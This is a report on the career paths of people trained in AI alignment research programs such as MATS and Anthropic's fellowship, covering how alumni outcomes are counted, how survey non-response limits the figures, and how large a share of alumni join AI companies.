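# Where alignment-trained researchers end up working, and how company pay affects it

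## Who alignment-trained researchers are and where they can work

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, and on detecting when they do not. Several hundred people a year now train for it full time, in short mentored programs, in fellowships that AI companies run, or in doctoral study. Afterwards they work for AI companies, nonprofits, universities or governments, or independently on grants. Funders, program directors and the researchers themselves tend to ask whether people with this training end up at AI companies and, if so, whether pay is the reason.

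There is no settled answer to where alignment-trained researchers end up working or how company pay affects that. Training programs track what their alumni do, but their counts disagree. Companies pay far more than other employers, but the gap alone doesn't show that pay decided anyone's choice. The evidence on alignment researchers is thin and comes mostly from the programs that trained them. The evidence on AI researchers in general is much stronger, but it may not apply to people who chose alignment.

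Where alignment-trained researchers work affects more than their own careers. Company employees study their employer's products, and outsiders may wonder how free they are to pick questions or report results that are awkward for the company. The employer also decides which results to publish. Skilled people outside the companies are needed to check the companies' claims about their models, which is harder if most skilled people work for the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, says in *Technical PhD Fellowships* that it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". Outside researchers, however, have less access. For example, OpenAI (2026) offers the external researchers in its new safety fellowship mentors and computing credits, but no access to its internal systems.

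### Three routes into the field

Short mentored programs take in the most people. The best known is MATS, a nonprofit that works mainly from Berkeley and London. Its fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project under a mentor, often a researcher at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute, and can then apply for 6 to 12 months of further funding. Pivotal, in London, and ERA, in Cambridge, are similar and take governance projects as well as technical ones. LASR Labs, also in London, puts participants in teams of three or four, and each team has to finish a paper. PIBBSS looks for researchers from other disciplines, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology or philosophy, and matches them with mentors in AI safety.

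ARENA is a machine-learning engineering bootcamp where participants work through coding exercises in pairs and start their own research project only in the last week. SPAR is a remote, part-time program, so a student can do it alongside a degree.

| Program | Length | Who enters | Approximate yearly intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, full time | Researchers and policy people; no machine-learning experience required | 300 or more |
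| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Undergraduates to working professionals | 800 |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, full time | People who code well in Python and know some of the mathematics | 90 |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, full time | Early-career researchers and professionals | 50 |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full time | Undergraduates, experienced engineers, science PhDs | 40 |
| ERA | 10 weeks, full time | Any career stage | 40 |
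| PIBBSS | About 3 months, full time | Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from other fields | 40 |

Most of the intake figures are estimates, and some are rough. MATS's *Summer 2026* cohort, the largest up to then, had 120 fellows, and MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. SPAR's parent organization, Kairos, reported 309 participants on 80 projects in fall 2025. At that ratio, the roughly 130 projects in spring 2026 would have had about 500 participants, and SPAR did not expect to run another round before the fall. ARENA ran three rounds in 2026, and the latest had room for about 30 people. Pivotal had a summer cohort of about 25, and Harvard University's listing *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow* gives dates for another cohort from February to April. PIBBSS expects about 20 fellows in its first winter cohort, in addition to its usual summer cohort.

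The numbers for LASR Labs and ERA are the least certain. LASR Labs runs two rounds a year. It named six supervisors for its winter 2026 round, which would mean 18 to 24 people if each supervisor led one team. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page gives a total of more than 200 fellows across all the programs ERA has run in a little over five years.

The numbers in the last column shouldn't be added together, because one person can appear in the records of two or three programs. ARENA, for example, advertises that its alumni go on to MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal. Not all participants do technical alignment research, since MATS also has tracks for policy, biosecurity and founding new organizations. Some may not work full time either, and a SPAR participant may spend five hours a week on the program. The programs are also very selective. Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants and gives a range of 1 to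 5% for similar programs. People who get in probably had good options already, so it is hard to say what a program changed.

Company fellowships are newer. Anthropic planned its first cohort, for March 2025, as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. Fellows were not formally Anthropic employees. The program now lasts four months, and Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. That averages more than 100 a year, and the current rate is presumably higher because the first cohort was small. Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or a machine learning background, and past fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity. OpenAI's fellowship is a pilot running nearly five months, from September 2026 to February 2027. It is open to social scientists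 and privacy specialists as well as computer scientists. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of places.

These fellowships overlap with the nonprofit programs. MATS's *Autumn 2026* cohort included an "Anthropic Stream", in which Anthropic researchers pitched the projects and supervised the fellows. Someone can train at a nonprofit while working with a company's staff the whole time.

Doctoral study is the slowest route and the hardest to count. The Future of Life Institute pays tuition and fees for five years of a PhD, but it lists only two fellows in its class of 2025 and took no applications in fall 2026 while it reconsidered the program. A British doctoral center in safe AI offers a program that takes four years full time. According to the University of York's *Applicant FAQs*, it admits about twelve students each September, from a wide range of disciplines, for a total of 60.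 The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 14 fellows, chosen from 240 applicants. Most were already doctoral students, in subjects including statistics and cognitive science, and three mention time at MATS in their biographies.

Together these schemes account for fewer than 30 new people a year. The number of doctoral students in alignment is certainly larger, because a student can write an alignment thesis with an ordinary supervisor and department funding without appearing on any list.

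### The places they can work

Five kinds of employer take these people on, and a sixth group has no employer.

- A frontier AI company trains the most capable general models. Anthropic is one, and its Alignment Science team supplies mentors to MATS.
- Other companies are all the remaining for-profit employers, from large technology firms to startups. Microsoft, for example, employs a 2023 ERA fellow to work on AI governance.
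- Nonprofits include the Alignment Research Center, a small group in Berkeley that looks for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave.
- Universities employ professors, postdoctoral researchers and research staff. Zhijing Jin, a Future of Life Institute fellow from the class of 2022, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Someone who leaves a short program to start a PhD also lands here, although the PhD is itself a route into the field.
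- Government means public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, where several ERA alumni work.
- Independent researchers live on grants or stipends and choose their own projects. A MATS fellow on a funded extension is close to this, with a stipend and a mentor but no job.

Two of the borders between these groups are unclear, and where one draws them can change the answer to the question about companies.

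For-profit safety startups are hard to classify as either industry or nonprofit work. MATS lists Apollo Research, Atla AI, Timaeus, Theorem Labs and several others together as AI safety organizations its alumni have founded, without noting which are companies and which are nonprofits. A researcher who joins a startup that sells safety tests to AI developers has gone into industry by legal form, but the startup's purpose may have more in common with a nonprofit's than with OpenAI's. I don't expect one rule to suit every use. Legal form matters for questions about pay, because a startup can offer its staff shares and a nonprofit cannot, but who the customers are matters more for questions about independence.

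Jobs on safety teams at frontier AI companies are more contentious. MATS lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research together as "long-term homes for safety research". The Future of Life Institute takes nearly the opposite view. Its fellows must acknowledge its assessment that joining a company that is racing to build human-level or superhuman AI, and is not pushing for strong binding regulation, is a net negative for humanity "even on a safety team". It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. Fellows agree that if they join one of them within two years of finishing, they will give half of their gross pay, including stock options and bonuses, to charity. One program can therefore count a job as a success while another counts the same job as a loss, and a single figure for "alumni working in AI safety" doesn't show this disagreement.

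Researchers can also stop working on alignment without changing employers if their company dissolves their safety team. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) cites a New Yorker investigation that reported OpenAI had dissolved two such teams, one for "superalignment" and one for "AGI readiness".

Any drift would be into capabilities work, which mainly aims to make AI systems more able, not safer. Capabilities and safety work overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The Future of Life Institute counts work that raises the general competence of AI systems as safety research only if it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. That is a sensible test for a funder reading a proposal, but it is of little use to someone who has only a job title to go on. Even the title "Anthropic fellow" is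 now ambiguous. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that the program began with a focus on safety and now has five tracks, including machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning.

### Flow, stock and total compensation

Claims about where alignment researchers work often confuse the flow, which is where each year's new graduates go, with the stock, which is where everyone in the field works at a given time. For example, a field might have 1,000 people, 30% of them in companies. If 200 new graduates join in a year, 60% of them go to companies and nobody leaves, the company share of the stock rises only to 35%. Most new graduates would then be going to companies while most of the field still worked elsewhere.

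Total compensation is salary plus bonus plus the yearly value of equity (company shares or options), which employees usually earn over several years. Nonprofits, universities and governments have no shares to give, so comparing salaries alone leaves out part of what a company offers. Equity is also the least certain part of compensation, because shares in a private company are worth only what someone will eventually pay for them, and employees who leave early usually forfeit any equity they have not yet earned.

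## How to count where trainees end up

Anyone who counts where alumni work has to decide whom to include, when to look, who employs each person, what kind of employer that is, what kind of work the person does, and how to report the people nobody could trace. Two people can make these decisions carefully for the same program and still get very different answers.

### The steps in order

The first step is to list the alumni, because every percentage is a share of that list. A program can list everyone it admitted, everyone who finished, or everyone who finished before a certain date. Leaving out dropouts probably makes the results look better, since some will have left because the field didn't suit them. Including current participants has the same effect, because they are working on AI safety more or less by definition. Clay, in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, collected 647 LinkedIn profiles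 of current participants and alumni from nine fellowships. About a fifth of these people had done at least one other fellowship, so a list that combines programs can count the same person more than once.

A count can use the same date for everyone or a fixed time after each person finished, such as 12 months. A single date is easier and shows where all alumni are at that moment (the stock). But it mixes people who finished last month with people who finished three years ago, so the result can shift just because a program has grown and more of its alumni are recent. A fixed interval shows where each cohort went (the flow), so cohorts can be compared.

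Later versions of a figure also tend to omit its cut-off date. In 2025, MATS advertised that 80% of alumni "who graduated before 2025" were working on AI safety or security. In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS gave about the same percentage for its alumni with no cut-off date, so readers can't tell whether it includes the newer cohorts.

Some trainees have two employers and some have none. One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that they planned to join Anthropic and pause their PhD "for the foreseeable future". This person could be counted under the university, the company or both. A reasonable rule is to record the employer that takes up most of the person's time and note the other separately. Independent researchers need their own category, or they will look like missing data.

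The next step is to sort the employers into types. Safety startups are hard to classify, and the word "company" is ambiguous because it can mean a frontier AI company or any for-profit employer. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), by Ryan Kidd of MATS, a commenter called it alarming that 27% of alumni were at "frontier labs", and later corrected the comment. The figure covered for-profit companies of all kinds, and it was a share of only the alumni who work on AI safety, equal to 22% of all alumni. If the records keep each employer's name as well as its type, other people can regroup the employers later.

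Roles are harder to classify than employers. The alumnus who was leaving a PhD for Anthropic was going to be a "Member of Technical Staff". The title doesn't show that the job was alignment research, on a team that builds deliberately misaligned models to study them. Whoever classifies a role has to know the team or ask the person. They also have to define safety work beforehand, because otherwise it is easy to decide borderline cases in the program's favor.

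*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 AI safety training programs and found none that had set its outcome measures before a cohort started. One of the 17, BlueDot Impact, advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but it doesn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates.

The number of trainees nobody could trace should be reported separately. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that they resemble the people who were traced, while counting them as having left the field gives the lowest possible estimate of how many stayed. Only two of the 17 programs publish a response rate for the survey behind their claims, so outsiders can't tell how many people are missing from the others' figures.

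### Asking people or looking them up

A survey can reveal alignment work that job titles don't show, such as work done in someone's spare time or on a grant without an employer. But many people don't answer surveys. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to reply to an email from their old program, so surveys are likely to overstate how many stayed.

Searching LinkedIn and personal websites doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation, so it can cover more people, but how many more depends on where the search starts. Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimated that they were a third to a half of all alumni. For MATS, Clay found 218 profiles, or 49% of the 446 fellows MATS counted, which is only slightly more than the 46% who answered the 2024 MATS survey. A program that looks up every name on its own list should do better, because it can also find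 alumni whose profiles don't mention the program.

The missing half of the profiles may not be a random sample either. One commenter on Clay's post suggested that some alumni have left AI safety for fields where the MATS name means less to employers, and that others are senior enough to have deleted it to avoid unsolicited messages. The commenter thought the first explanation more likely. If so, a profile search undercounts people who left the field, much as a survey does.

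Profiles also don't reliably show whether a job at an AI company is safety or capabilities work. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, used personal judgment to decide who worked in AI safety, and described the results as directional only.

The two methods work best together. A program can look up everyone on its list, then write only to the people it couldn't find or whose role is unclear. When it has both a profile and a survey answer for the same person, it can compare them to see how often the profile was wrong.

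### A worked example: the MATS survey of 2024

In September 2024 MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded, so there were about 157 in all, and about 85 didn't respond.

Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities. The remaining fifth were doing other things, including one who had a postdoctoral job on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

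It would be natural to add the first two figures and conclude that 78% of alumni went into alignment. But 78% of 72 people is 56 people, and 56 is all that the survey confirms. If none of the 85 missing alumni worked on alignment, the true share was 56 out of 157, or about 36%. If all of them did, it was 141 out of 157, or about 90%. These are the non-response bounds, the lowest and highest values the result could take if everyone who didn't answer fell on one side. In general, if *n* of *N* alumni answer and *k* of them are in a category, the bounds are

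*k* / *N* and (*k* + *N* − *n*) / *N*.

The gap between them, here 54 percentage points, always equals the share of people who didn't answer. Surveying a larger program would narrow it only if a larger share replied.

| Work in 2024 | Respondents | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share of alumni | Highest possible share of alumni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment job or internship | 35 | 49% | 22% | 76% |
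| Independent alignment research | 21 | 29% | 13% | 68% |
| Either of these | 56 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Capabilities job or internship | 1 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 55% |

The extremes are unlikely, so the bounds are mainly useful for working out what a claim requires. For a majority of alumni to have been working on alignment, at least 23 of the 85 missing people (27%) had to be doing so. That seems quite likely for people who had finished an alignment program a year or two before. If the missing alumni were half as likely as the respondents to work on alignment, the true share was about 57%. It is therefore fair to conclude from the survey that most alumni were working on alignment, but not that 78% were.

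The capabilities figure is much less reliable because it is based on one person. If 15 of the 85 alumni missing from the survey had gone into capabilities work, the true share would have been about 10%, but the survey results would have been the same.

MATS also had to correct that figure. It first reported 7% and listed five alumni in capabilities work. Two of the five had not finished the program before winter 2023–24, so they didn't belong to the group. Two of the other three had first answered in September 2024, too late for the data behind the statistics. That left one person in 72, or 1.4%. Adding the two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would mislead, because several other alumni had also answered late and would still be left out. The figure fell by four-fifths only because MATS changed who was on the list and the date when it stopped accepting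 answers.

The survey is reasonable evidence that people stayed in the field, but it doesn't show how many went to companies. A reader asked MATS whether "alignment" included safety jobs at AI labs, and what percentage of alumni had gone to labs in any role. MATS answered that people on labs' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category, and that some had also chosen capabilities. It didn't have the percentage because the survey data on employers were incomplete, so it was researching separately where each person worked and planned to publish that later. The 35 people with alignment jobs could therefore have been mostly at Anthropic or mostly at nonprofits.

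### Overlap, timing and the missing comparison

One job can fit more than one category. Of the three alumni whom MATS still listed under capabilities, one described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, so this person was doing both kinds of work. Another was at a startup incubator, working on startups meant to improve AI safety. Only the third, on Anthropic's pretraining team, was clearly doing capabilities work. Anyone publishing a count has to state whether it allows several answers per person or only one. If it allows several, the shares may add up to more than 100%.

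Undefined categories make this worse. An unsigned web analysis of a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 puts nearly everyone in some cohorts at a "frontier lab" and nearly everyone in the same cohorts at an "AI safety org". It doesn't define "frontier lab", and it counts blank answers as "no". Those shares aren't reliable enough to quote unless MATS publishes the survey itself, with definitions.

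Counting too early is another common problem. In 2025 MATS announced that 75 of the 98 researchers in its latest program were continuing in a six-month extension. Anyone counting a month into the extension would have found more than three quarters of the 98 working on AI safety, even if no employer had hired any of them.

Outcomes can look quite different once the extension ends. MATS followed up with the 36 participants in its spring 2024 extension about five months after it finished, and 18 responded. Of those, a third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, and three (17%) had no work. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS could identify only one who had, in a technical job outside safety. Because half the group didn't respond, the share of all 36 without work could have been anywhere from 8% to 58%. Five months may also be too soon to check, since independent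 researchers can find jobs later or leave the field when their grants run out. Thomas-Walters suggests checking 18 months after the admissions decision.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show what the program changed, because that requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what the same people would have done without it. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment anyway, so a high placement rate may mostly reflect whom the program admits. None of the 17 programs in the audit has published a comparison group. Those that discuss the counterfactual rely on asking participants what they think would have happened.

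Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers faster, and doesn't need to be the only reason someone got hired. That is a reasonable goal, but testing whether MATS meets it still requires comparing how long people with and without the program took to find their first safety job.

Rejected applicants could provide a comparison group. Programs score their applicants, and those just above the cutoff are probably about as able as those just below it. If the two groups later end up in different places, the program is a likely cause. This method, called regression discontinuity, relies on scores being imprecise near the cutoff, and there is some evidence that they are. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, the two who had done best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Programs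 already hold the scores, and many outcomes are public, so Thomas-Walters thinks programs could make this comparison for past cohorts without a new survey. They would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores. Most cohorts are too small to give a clear answer alone, so several programs would have to pool their data.

The method measures the effect only on people near the cutoff, so a program that matters most to its few strongest participants could look useless. The method also doesn't account for whom employers would have hired without the program. If a company would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the program has changed who got the job but hasn't added a researcher to the field.

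Testing whether a training program leads people to join AI companies would require recording each applicant's employer as well as whether they work on safety. If applicants rejected just below the cutoff join AI companies as often as those accepted just above it, the program probably isn't why people like them go there.

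## Where alumni of training programs and fellowships work

Most alumni of the nonprofit programs stay in AI safety, and most of those who stay work outside companies. In 2025 about 22% of MATS alumni had safety jobs at for-profit companies. Company-run fellowships send a larger share of their fellows to companies. Anthropic, for example, hired more than 40% of its first cohort. These figures come from the programs themselves or from one person's LinkedIn search, and some cover policy people as well as alignment researchers.

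### MATS alumni

When MATS opened applications for summer 2026, it reported that it had had 446 fellows over four years, that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security, and that about 10% had co-founded startups in the field. By August 2026, MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* gave a total of 527 fellows, and the share working in the field was still 80%.

The unchanged 80% may be an old result applied to a larger group, since the 2025 version covered only alumni who had finished before that year. At least a third of the 527 finished later, since 98 people took part in the summer 2025 program and the total has grown by 81 since the 446 count. If only 60% of these newer alumni were in the field, the overall share would be 73%. The share could also be higher than 80%, because many recent fellows are still on MATS's funded extension. The founder figure also has a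 broader definition than before. In 2025 MATS counted only founders who had finished before that year and whose startups were still active, but the later announcement has neither condition.

The sector figures that people quote come from the 2025 count. Forum comments give them as 80% in safety, 10% in capabilities and 27% at AI companies, which adds up to 117%. According to a correction under *AI safety undervalues founders*, the 27% covers only the alumni in safety, so the shares of all alumni are:

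- 22% in safety work at for-profit companies
- 58% in safety work elsewhere, meaning at nonprofits, universities or government bodies, or independently
- 10% in capabilities work
- 10% in neither.

At least 22% of alumni therefore work at companies in some role. The share could be as high as 42% if everyone in the last two groups also works for a company. Some of them surely do, since software firms employ many people who do neither safety nor capabilities research.

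It is less clear how many of the 22% work at frontier AI companies, because for-profit employers also include startups such as Goodfire, which does interpretability research. A commenter told Ryan Kidd of MATS about a recruiting workshop several years earlier, whose clearest effect on any participant was that one quit a job to do capabilities work at OpenAI. Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni worked on capabilities at frontier companies, and that very few worked at OpenAI at all. If so, about four in five of the alumni doing capabilities work were outside frontier companies.

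The 10% is higher than in the 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, where three respondents, about 4%, reported capabilities work. But more than half of the alumni didn't answer that survey, and the two counts cover different cohorts, so the difference doesn't show that more alumni are leaving for capabilities work.

MATS's homepage lists 24 organizations that have hired alumni, and only four of them are large AI companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta AI. The others include the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation nonprofit METR and the think tank RAND. The list shows the range of employers but not what share of alumni each one hired.

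The alumni profiles on the same page give more detail about how people move between jobs. Johannes Treutlein finished MATS in summer 2022, started a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. A count of employers would have placed Treutlein at a university in 2023 and at a company in 2025. Thomas Larsen went from MATS to the nonprofit MIRI, left to found an advocacy group, and now works at the AI Futures Project, another nonprofit. A single count misses moves like these, and people who first spend a few years in a PhD or on a grant may join companies only after the count.

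Having a mentor at a company doesn't determine where someone ends up working. Four of the alumni MATS profiled worked with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who moved from MIRI to Anthropic. Treutlein and Nina Panickssery joined Anthropic, while Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, a research nonprofit. MATS chose these profiles to attract applicants, so they don't show how common each path is.

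Some alumni think their mentors helped their job prospects. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 about what they had gained from the program. The most common answer, from 32 of 123 respondents, was better research or technical skills, while 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and the answers don't show what would have happened without MATS.

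### The first months after a program

The 80% figure is consistent with the follow-up of MATS's spring 2024 extension. Of the 18 people who responded about five months after the extension, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work, which puts 83% in the field. The other 17% had no work, and hardly any of the respondents had reached a frontier AI company.

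The kind of work differs, since more than half of the 18 were independent researchers or PhD students. Only one is listed as working at a technical safety organization, although about 17% had found work at established organizations according to another passage of the same follow-up. One had co-founded a nonprofit, Decode Research. A high share "in AI safety" can therefore include many people with temporary funding and no employer.

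Near the end of the extension, 16 participants described their plans, and most had wanted a job. Seven named working at an existing organization as their first choice and nine as their second, and some of these answers included capabilities or general engineering roles. At least 60% worried that they lacked the experience for technical jobs, such as the three to five years of engineering that leading AI companies asked for. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas or location.

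For the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors rated 56 fellows from the program that preceded this extension and judged that 23 of them (41%) could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company. But the follow-up found no clear case of anyone joining the frontier company they had aimed for.

Two things explain at least part of this gap. The follow-up probably missed some of the strongest candidates, because anyone who got a job straight after the main program had little reason to take the extension. Some people who are good enough for an offer also don't get one. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organizations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. They therefore hire very selectively and turn away promising people. MATS also found that AI automation was raising the standard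 for a new researcher's contributions.

These interviews matter for any explanation based on pay, because if 23 people want company jobs and the companies have room for five, 18 of them will work elsewhere whatever the companies pay. A count of employers doesn't show whether an alumnus at a nonprofit turned down a company job or was never offered one.

It isn't clear whether later cohorts have done better. Kidd says that placements, mentors' ratings and scores on a coding test have risen consistently, but he has not published the figures. MATS has become more selective, accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, it made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants, or roughly 5.5%.

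MATS may also be selecting a different kind of person. One commenter argued that more mentors now look only for machine-learning skill, because the employers with the most money want it, and that fewer fellows care about catastrophic risk from AI. Kidd agreed that a growing number of mentors care mainly about how well someone carries out research, but considered this a strength and rejected the commenter's claim that the typical fellow had become weaker. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth programs said the earlier one had more outstanding people but also more very weak ones.

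The scoring formula for the 2026 empirical track fits the description of an engineering-heavy program. Research skills made up 50% of an applicant's score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Machine-learning engineering counted for half of technical execution and software engineering for 30%, so engineering skills, which AI companies also hire for, made up 28% of the whole score.

If this shift matters, the company share should be higher among recent alumni than among early ones. The 2025 survey can't show whether it is, because it doesn't define "frontier lab". The timing of follow-ups is also a problem. The spring 2024 extension lasted four months and took 36 people, but MATS now admits more than 80% of fellows to an extension of 6 to 12 months, so most would still be on MATS funding at a follow-up five months after the main program.

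### Nine fellowships on LinkedIn

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships. MATS accounts for 218 of the profiles, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) for 118, ERA for 84 and Pivotal for 67. The rest come from Talos Network, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

Clay estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. When a commenter asked how many were at frontier AI companies, Clay answered that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked there outside the safety teams. That figure excludes safety team members, so the total must be higher, but Clay did not give the total.

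Clay's 4.5% and Kidd's 2% measure different things. Kidd counted people doing capabilities work, while Clay counted anyone at a frontier company who was not explicitly on a safety team, which could include people in policy, security or communications. The nine programs Clay covered also train many people for such roles, whereas MATS mostly trains technical researchers.

The mix of programs also affects the finding about nonprofits. About a third of the profiles come from GovAI, Talos, Tarbell and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which mainly prepare people for policy, governance or journalism. Much of that work is at think tanks and other nonprofits. If alignment researchers join companies more often than policy researchers do, the combined result overstates the share of alignment researchers at nonprofits. Clay did not publish results by sector for each program, which would show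 how large this effect is.

Another weakness is that the profiles cover only a third to half of all alumni. If they cover half, the true share in AI safety is between 40% and 90%. If they cover a third, it is between 27% and 93%. Clay also had no formal definition of safety work and described the method as "eyeballing it a bit". Several readers were surprised that the share was so high.

Clay pointed out that MATS had found a very similar figure. That is some reassurance, but the two counts are not independent, because a third of Clay's profiles are of MATS fellows.

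The dataset shows movement between fellowships more reliably, because programs listed on a profile can be counted without judging what counts as safety. Seventy-two people (11.1%) did another fellowship after the one that put them in the sample, and 80 (12.4%) had done one before. Clay thought the first number showed some inefficiency, since all nine programs are meant to lead directly to jobs. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if a fellowship is a way of paying for a career change, some people will need three months and others six.

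| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. With 84 and 218 profiles respectively, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Part of the reason may be that MATS fellows who want more time can stay on for an extension, which doesn't count as a new fellowship. ERA also seems to come earlier in people's careers. One commenter who had applied to several programs considered MATS and GovAI more senior than ERA, Pivotal and Talos. ERA's job placement results at 12 months would therefore include more people still in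 training. The PIBBSS figures are based on five people before and three after, which is too few for a comparison.

### Fellowships run by AI companies

Anthropic says that more than 40% of the fellows in its first cohort went on to join the company. In later postings, it says that 25–50% of fellows received offers. The first figure is a conversion rate, the share of participants whom the host hires, and the second is an offer rate. The conversion rate can't be higher than the offer rate, and it is lower when some people decline. If 20 of 40 fellows received offers and 15 accepted, the offer rate would be 50% and the conversion rate 37.5%.

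The figures therefore don't show whether conversion has fallen since the first cohort. More than 40% of that cohort were hired, so more than 40% must have had offers, which is in the upper part of the later range. The cohort was also small. Anthropic had planned for 10 to 15 people, and if it kept to that plan, it hired at least five out of 10 or seven out of 15, and one person changes the rate by seven to ten percentage points.

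More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and job offers to 25–50% of 200 people would come to 50 to 100 offers. MATS's 2025 count covered roughly 250 to 350 alumni, so the 22% in company safety jobs were about 55 to 75 people. In less than two years, Anthropic's fellowship may have led to as many offers from Anthropic as MATS had alumni in safety jobs at all companies combined. The comparison is rough, since some Anthropic fellows have not finished, some will have declined their offers, and not every offer was for safety work.

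The high rate is unsurprising because Anthropic chooses the fellows and its researchers supervise them for several months, so it knows far more about them than it could learn from an interview. Applicants are also more likely than most people to want to work there. The fellowship is a way to recruit researchers as well as train them, and its conversion rate mostly measures how well it recruits. The rate can't show how many fellows Anthropic would have hired anyway, or how many would otherwise have gone to a nonprofit or a university.

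The newer tracks outside safety make the conversion rate harder to interpret. It includes anyone who completes the track in machine-learning systems or reinforcement learning and joins Anthropic, even if their job is capabilities work. Using the rate as evidence about alignment researchers would require a separate figure for each track and the team each person joined.

OpenAI has no comparable result yet, because the first cohort of its safety fellowship runs until February 2027. Google DeepMind reaches trainees through programs run by other organizations. Its researchers mentor MATS fellows, and in 2024 participants in the MATS extension visited its London offices, where they met safety researchers and pitched their projects. If Google DeepMind later hires one of these trainees, MATS's statistics include that person among alumni at for-profit companies but don't record the company's part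 in the training.

Anthropic's program overlaps with MATS. In 2025, fellows from both worked together on a study of whether AI agents could exploit flaws in blockchain contracts. Someone who goes through both programs and joins Anthropic can be counted as a success by both, so adding up the placements that programs report would overstate the number of new researchers at the company.

### Programs with little outcome data

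Public evidence on the smaller programs mostly lists where alumni have gone, without percentages that can be compared with those of MATS. ARENA names the programs its alumni enter next, and ERA names individual alumni and their employers. Clay's data on routes between programs show 13 links between MATS and SPAR and seven between MATS and ARENA. These counts are minimums, because people tend to leave less competitive programs off their profiles.

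For part-time programs such as SPAR, the right question may be whether participants later enter a full-time program. A 12-month count would miss a student who does SPAR in the second year of a degree and joins a company four years later. Kidd would bet that the average SPAR participant has much less research impact than the average MATS fellow, but admits that the comparison has many confounders. Kidd suggests a long-term study that tracks several programs in the same way.

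Such a study would also need to record where people worked before the program. Otherwise, a program that mostly admits people already in the field will seem to place them very well. One introductory alignment course checked the CVs and career plans of the 342 people it admitted and estimated that 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety. The share is probably higher for MATS and similar programs, since about one in eight people in Clay's sample had already done another fellowship.

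### Comparing the figures

The table gives the main results together. "In safety" has a slightly different meaning in each row.

| Group | Date | Sample | Method | In safety | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, programs up to summer 2023 | 2024 | 72 of about 157 | Survey | 78% | 29% independent; employers' sectors not reported |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | Late 2024 | 18 of 36 | Survey and interviews | 83%, including part-time work | 33% independent; 22% in PhDs; 17% without work |
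| MATS, finished before 2025 | 2025 | Roughly 250–350 alumni | MATS's career data | 80% | 22% in safety at companies; 58% in safety elsewhere; 10% in capabilities |
| MATS, all alumni | 2026 | 527 trained; number checked not given | Not stated | 80% | No sector split |
| Clay, nine fellowships | About 2025 | 647 profiles, a third to half of alumni | LinkedIn, AI tools and personal judgment | About 80% | Most of those in safety at nonprofits; 4.5% of all at frontier companies outside safety teams |
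| Anthropic fellows, first cohort | 2025 | 10–15 planned | Company's own figure | Not reported | More than 40% joined Anthropic |
| Anthropic fellows, later postings | 2025–26 | Not given | Company's own figure | Not reported | 25–50% received offers from Anthropic |

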